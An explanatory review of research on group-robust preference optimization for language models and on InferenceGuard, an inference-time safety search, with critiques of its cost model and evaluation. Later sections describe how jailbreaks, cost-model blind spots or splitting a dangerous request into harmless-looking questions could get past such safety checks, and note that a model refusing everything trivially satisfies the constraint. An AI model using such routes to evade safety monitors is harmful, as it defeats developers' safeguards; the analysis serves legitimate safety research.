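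When the groups differed only in size, the advantage over reweighting was smaller, and in one variant group-robust IPO only matched simple reweighting. With another set of features, group-robust IPO overfitted and made larger worst-group reward errors than ordinary IPO, although group-robust DPO did best. Simple reweighting thus seems to solve most of the problem of unequal group sizes, and the adaptive weights mainly help when one group is harder to learn.

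The team then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country, and the model replied with the letter of an answer. Averaged over five seeds, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-country loss than ordinary IPO and a higher worst-country accuracy (the share of test pairs the model ordered correctly). It also narrowed the gaps in loss between countries.

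The paper shows these results only as charts. The accuracy scale has marks at 70% and 75%, which suggests a gain of a few percentage points. The loss scale has marks from 1,600 to 2,000. The losses are this large because β was 0.01, which sets the target for h at 50 and the loss before preference training at 50², or 2,500. The team kept a tenth of the data for testing, so Egypt would have had about 57 test questions and Japan about 71, and a gain of a few percentage points would be a few questions per run. They compared their method only with ordinary IPO in this experiment, so it's unclear from the results whether simple reweighting would have done as well.

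The survey data record how opinion divides within each country, and the authors say their goal is to match those divisions. In training, however, they used each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. On a yes-or-no question, training therefore treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. The experiment tests how well the model learns each country's most common view and does not represent minorities within a country.

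### What a high loss means

Training on individual votes instead would have caused another problem. If a group splits evenly on every question, any change that lowers the loss for one half raises it by at least as much for the other, so the group's DPO loss can never fall below ln 2. Suppose a second group mostly agrees and has a loss of 0.5 that could fall further. With a step size of 1 and unchanged losses, the evenly split group would have about 98% of the weight after 20 rounds, and training would nearly stop for the second group, the only one it could still help.

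Labelling errors have the same effect, but milder. If a random tenth of a unanimous group's labels are wrong, the group's loss can't fall below about 0.33, however well the model serves it. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization alongside Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand such errors, but the two methods address different problems. One remedy would be to measure each group's loss against the lowest it could reach, though this requires estimating that minimum. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods for diverse preferences generally treat all preferences as equally strong and reliable. A group with a mild preference can produce the same data as a group with a great deal at stake.

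Protecting the worst-served group also lowers the reward for everyone else. A lemma in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers a policy that gives the majority Δ more reward than a cautious alternative, and gives a minority with share ε of the population Δ less. The policy's average reward is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so any minority smaller than half the population loses out when the objective is average reward. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 10, choosing the cautious policy raises the minority's reward by 10 and lowers the average by 8.

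Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative, and offer a compromise:

(1 − χ) × (weighted average loss) + χ × (largest group loss).

In their artificial setting, raising χ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss, as expected. They don't say how to choose χ for a real application. This is more a decision about how much one group should give up for another than a gap in the method, and no experiment can settle it.

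### When nobody has named the groups

Ramesh and colleagues assume that the data is already sorted into groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), published a few months earlier, includes a method for sorting users into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Developers still have to choose the number of groups and know which comparisons came from the same person.

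Their experiments show clearly how a single reward model fails. With two equally large groups, it predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original, Tulu2-7B, when judging by each group's preferences:

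| Training | Pair 1: group A / B | Pair 2: group A / B | Pair 3: group A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, A ten times larger | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF improved on the last row by 10 to 15 percentage points for group B. But its training data appear to have had equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and the gain over that row was 2 to 8 points. GPT-4 also simulated the users, and the test had only 50 instructions. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied the minority's share of the data and found that MaxMin-RLHF performed worse for the minority as that share fell. The paper proposes learning what the groups have in common from all the data, so that less has to be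 learned from a small group's own comparisons.

The two methods also define "badly served" differently. Chakraborty and colleagues use low predicted reward, while Ramesh and colleagues use high prediction error. Pairwise choices reveal only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to one group's reward model would leave the predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. Prediction error avoids that problem, but it can be high because a group's members disagree with each other, even if the group has not been neglected.

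Finding groups is harder still when the comparisons are anonymous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that such data can't reveal the average reward across users, and that DPO on pooled data instead follows the Borda count, a voting rule that favours responses that tend to beat the alternatives. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and others found that choices between two responses can be too little information to distinguish hidden groups, and that richer feedback, such as preferences among three, may be necessary. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers the sizes of groups from unlabelled pairs, but treats the problem as inherently ill-conditioned. It also aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size, rather than to help the worst-served group.

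Wrong group labels reduce the benefit too. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which despite its name uses an unrelated method, tested this on film ratings. With correct clusters, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 points. As the researchers randomized more of the labels, accuracy fell and the gap widened. With all the labels random, the gain disappeared.

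*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found signs in simulated robot tasks that fitting each person separately can produce more total benefit than fitting groups, once each person has supplied enough comparisons. If so, fitting groups is mainly useful when data is scarce.

### Whether the worst-served group should decide

A worst-group objective is one of several ways to combine people's interests. *TriAlign* (2026) adds a term based on Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together, to the usual average. The choice of rule can change which policy wins, as in this invented example:

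| Policy | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | **6** | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 5 | **24** | 4 |
| Z | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

The worst-group (max-min) rule prefers Z to Y, although Z takes 1.5 from group 1 to give group 2 only 0.5. It would still prefer Z if group 1 lost far more or had a thousand times as many members. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats this rule as the limit of a family of rules with an adjustable parameter, so developers can choose a rule between the extremes.

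Developers can't avoid choosing an aggregation rule either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training a reward model on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors already applies such a rule but leaves it unstated. Ramesh and colleagues at least state theirs, so a developer who rejects it can see what to change.

*Position* (2026) objects to the more basic idea that alignment means satisfying preferences. It argues that developers should first set a non-negotiable objective floor and allow for differing values only above it, even though the floor would rule out many preferences that people hold. Group Robust Preference Optimization has no such floor. If a group consistently preferred dangerous answers and the model was slow to learn them, the algorithm would give that group more weight.

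## 2025 and 2026: safety limits on language model output, and the work's place in industry

Group Robust Preference Optimization changes a language model's weights, so developers must retrain the model whenever their requirements change. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and steers the output as the model generates it. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) used this approach to bring Sauté RL's almost-sure constraint to language models, in a system they called InferenceGuard. Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the work in 2026 under a slightly more cautious title, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

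### Writing within a budget

Ji and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The task cost comes only at the end, when a learned reward model scores the complete response for helpfulness (a high reward counts as a low cost). A second learned model, the cost model, also assigns safety costs to partial responses, so the system can drop a harmful response early. The safety state z tracks the remaining budget as it does in Sauté, and a response that uses up its budget incurs a large penalty, n.

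Sauté trains a policy on these altered costs, whereas InferenceGuard searches through candidate responses. In the main experiments, it generated 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the 32 with the best scores, generated another 128 from those, and repeated this until the responses were 128 tokens long. If every candidate in a round failed the safety check, the system tried once more, barring each token from the positions where it had appeared in the failed candidates. The algorithm has no fixed refusal to return, so after the second attempt it continued with the best candidates it had, even if all of them had failed.

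To score a response that is only a quarter written, the search has to predict how it will end. A critic makes this prediction from z and the language model's internal states, the stored numbers from which the model computes its next token. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the models it steers. It estimates the finished response's task cost and the probability that the response will be within budget. If that probability is above one half, the candidate's score is the estimated task cost; otherwise it is n. For finished responses, the search uses the actual scores from the reward and cost models.

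To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the base model write five responses to each training prompt, scored them, and taught the critic to predict the result from every point in a response. Because the critic's two outputs have separate training targets, a developer can change n without retraining. They also tested a version that has no critic and applies the reward and cost models directly to partial responses.

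### The theorem and the search

The safety theorem is close to Sauté's and likewise assumes that the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with finite expected cost. The new part of the proof extends the result to discrete tokens and to policies that observe only the model's internal states. It assumes that those states preserve all the information that determines the costs and the next state. This assumption is plausible because the language model computes its next token from those states, but it doesn't ensure that a critic can learn to predict the cost model's output.

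The finite-cost condition is easier to meet here than in robotics, because the model alone chooses its tokens and can refuse or stop at once, at little or no safety cost. The theorem therefore probably applies to ordinary chat, but a model that never answers anything would also satisfy the constraint. In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, the developers acknowledge that a "dumb model" can easily achieve high safety and say they aim to combine safety with high rewards.

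InferenceGuard does not find the optimal policy that the theorem describes. It uses a finite penalty, as Sauté does, and examines only 128 of the vast number of possible continuations in each round. Its critic learned from responses that the base model wrote unaided, so the critic's predictions don't account for the search that follows. A continuation with an estimated 45% chance of ending over budget also passes the check, although a later round may discard it.

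The abstract explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", although the theorem establishes a probability of exactly one for the ideal policy. The evidence for the working system is experimental.

### Results at a budget of 10

Ji and colleagues used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University that covers 19 categories of harm. They steered two models with seven billion parameters each: Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. They compared InferenceGuard with several other ways of steering a model:

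- Best-of-N writes N complete responses and picks the one with the best score.
- Beam search works in rounds, as InferenceGuard does.
- ARGS chooses one token at a time.

The Lagrangian versions of these methods use a fixed λ of 5, and the safety-state versions use the same budget penalty as InferenceGuard. Each cell gives the share of responses within budget, the average reward and the seconds per response:

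| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% / 6.15 / 1.1 | 75.9% / 5.83 / 1.2 |
| ARGS with cost model | 81.6% / 0.19 / 78 | 98.4% / 0.01 / 90 |
| Best-of-200, Lagrangian | 54.2% / 5.25 / 58 | 85.8% / 6.61 / 58 |
| Best-of-200, safety state | 60.1% / 7.51 / 58 | 97.8% / 9.01 / 58 |
| Beam search (128), Lagrangian | 50.2% / 6.58 / 32 | 87.4% / 8.63 / 64 |
| Beam search (128), safety state | 58.9% / 8.29 / 39 | 97.4% / 10.31 / 39 |
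| InferenceGuard (128) | 88.1% / 7.08 / 65 | 99.7% / 10.26 / 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic (128) | 91.0% / 6.81 / 71 | 100% / 10.27 / 39 |

InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models. On Alpaca, though, about 9% of its responses went over budget, so it was far from staying within budget almost surely. Beaver had already learned to avoid much of the harm, and three quarters of its unaided responses were within budget.

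The Lagrangian rows are a weak comparison because a Lagrangian score trades total safety cost against reward, while the table reports how often a response exceeds a threshold. The researchers also tried a multiplier other than 5 only once, when using 10 raised the best-of-500 result on Alpaca from 52.2% to 54.0%.

InferenceGuard's contribution is clearer when it is compared with beam search that uses a safety state. On Beaver the gain is small, since that baseline already kept 97.4% of responses within budget, with the same running time and practically the same reward. On Alpaca the share within budget rose from 58.9% with the baseline to 88.1% with InferenceGuard without its critic. The main difference between those two methods is InferenceGuard's second attempt with barred tokens, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the critic raised the share by another three percentage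 points.

Barring tokens may also make the text worse. When a user asked Alpaca how to make someone doubt their own abilities, InferenceGuard with the critic answered that "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves". Its average reward on Alpaca was higher than the base model's but well below that of beam search with a safety state. In the extreme case, ARGS with the cost model produced rambling, half-grammatical text that was nearly always within budget on Beaver and earned almost no reward.

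InferenceGuard took about 33 times as long as the base model on Beaver and 65 times as long on Alpaca, for responses no longer than a paragraph. The tests ran on V100 graphics processors, which were old by 2025. Newer chips would reduce these times, but generating 128 candidates for each response used would still be expensive for a service with many users.

The 100% result also needs a margin of error. The test set has 3,400 samples, but Ji and colleagues don't state how many they ran. If they ran all of them with zero failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.09%, or one response in 1,100. If they ran 500, the limit is 0.6%. Both limits apply to the average over prompts like those in the test, and a particular prompt could be much more dangerous. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on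 the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one given prompt. They use the model's internal states to direct the search towards the continuations most likely to be harmful.

### Errors in the cost model

All these percentages depend on one cost model, which Ji and colleagues used to train the critic, guide the search and evaluate the finished responses. The search picks a response that the cost model rates as safe whenever the final candidates include one. The safety rate therefore measures how often the search finds such a response, and it does not count harm that the cost model misses.

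Such errors matter more when the search covers many candidates. Suppose a dangerous question produces 100 candidates, of which 96 are harmful, and the cost model rejects 94 of those and none of the harmless ones. It has caught 98% of the harmful responses, but two of the six that remain are harmful. The search then picks the response that the reward model scores as most helpful, which may well be one that answers the dangerous question rather than one that declines. The measured safety rate would still be 100%. Human reviewers, or a second cost model not used in the search, could detect the problem, but the paper's evaluation has neither. The paper does print sample responses from each method for readers to compare.

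The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the theory, which requires safety costs that are never negative. The base Alpaca model's average cost was 1.33. If no cost were negative, that average would allow at most 13% of responses to exceed 10, but about 70% did. Either the cost model gives some text negative scores, or the averages are on a different scale from the budget. Several of the reported averages are negative, the lowest at −4.21. If negative scores entered the running total, a response could exceed the budget with a dangerous instruction, and harmless sentences afterwards could bring the total back below it. The theorem applies only if the implementation prevents this, for instance by counting negative scores as zero, and the paper does not mention such a step.

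A budget of 10 has meaning only in relation to the cost model that measures it. An engineer can relate a robot's budget to collisions or worn parts. For a language model, a developer would have to read responses that the cost model scores at 9 and 11, judge whether 10 is a sensible limit, and repeat this after replacing the cost model.

### Jailbreaks and later methods

The experiments did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Ji and colleagues say they want to check in future work whether their guarantees still hold against them. The theorem applies to honest and hostile prompts alike, so the difficulty is practical. A jailbreak might make acceptable candidates so rare that 128 samples contain none, or lead the model to phrase harmful content in a way the cost model doesn't detect.

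Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, did test a method on jailbreaks. Their method makes small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, rather than searching through responses, and repeats this until OpenAI's moderation service gives the response a low harm score. They tested it with 2,000 adversarial prompts and 400 direct harmful requests on five models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters, and the service flagged almost none of the final responses as harmful. However, the same service guided the adjustments and judged the results, so the evaluation, like InferenceGuard's, would miss any harm that the scorer guiding the method fails to detect.

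Other researchers have gone back to the Lagrangian method, which Ji and colleagues had rejected partly because its multiplier needs tuning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the multiplier from a small calibration set by solving a convex problem with one unknown. The result corresponds to the solution of the expected-cost problem for methods that choose among complete responses, such as best-of-N, but the authors call it a heuristic for methods that steer token by token. In their tests, best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier did better than the other inference-time methods and came close to models fine-tuned for the purpose.

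That weakens the argument from tuning, and a calibrated multiplier would be a fairer baseline for InferenceGuard than a fixed λ of 5. But the constraint again limits only average cost. For a chatbot that might be asked how to make a weapon, an almost-sure limit is still closer to what developers want, provided the cost model can detect a harmful answer.

### Safety research at Huawei

Huawei led the InferenceGuard project, which relied heavily on students and on material that other researchers had made public. Two of the paper's three joint lead authors, Xiaotong Ji of Imperial College London and Shyam Sundhar Ramesh of University College London, did the work as Huawei interns. Ramesh had also led the work on Group Robust Preference Optimization. Three more of the six authors, including Bou Ammar, were affiliated with University College London. The Peking University group had released the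 dataset, the cost model and Beaver, and the authors thank the group for sharing code and helping them reproduce results.

Bou Ammar was its corresponding author, and his other affiliation was Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists language models, vision-language models, robotics and reinforcement learning among his interests. The aims of the safety papers are those of their author teams and may not reflect his personal views on AI risk.

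Huawei's British research arm gave its reasons for this work in *Safe and Robust Autonomous Decision Making with AI* (2021), a two-page research agenda that names no author. It warns that current reinforcement learning methods are "highly fragile" when their surroundings change slightly, and that random exploration is unsuitable where failure could be catastrophic. It cites two of the team's own papers, the 2019 work on worst-case simulators and SAMBA, as evidence and possible remedies. The research arm hopes researchers and practitioners will test their algorithms better before deployment, and proposes a joint research programme on the open problems. The document includes no commitments about how Huawei will test or release its products.

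Huawei has products to which such research could apply. In a partner profile published by the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI, 2026), the company says that it continues to invest in its foundation models, its assistant Celia and its driving agents. Noah's Ark Lab also has ties to Huawei's own language models, and it defended one of them against an accusation of copying, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei's AI Lab Denies that One of its Pangu Models Copied Alibaba's Qwen*. But the InferenceGuard experiments used Alpaca and Beaver, and the earlier methods ran on simulated robots, so the published results don't show that any Huawei product uses these methods.

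Before using InferenceGuard in a product, a company would need a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. InferenceGuard's theorem could support one step of that argument, that an ideal search keeps the specified cost within the budget. The company would also need evidence that the cost model recognises the relevant harms, that the actual search comes close enough to the ideal one, and that users cannot reach the model without the search. This last condition fails if the company releases the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without InferenceGuard. The budget also applies to each response separately, so a user could split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions and stay within budget on each.
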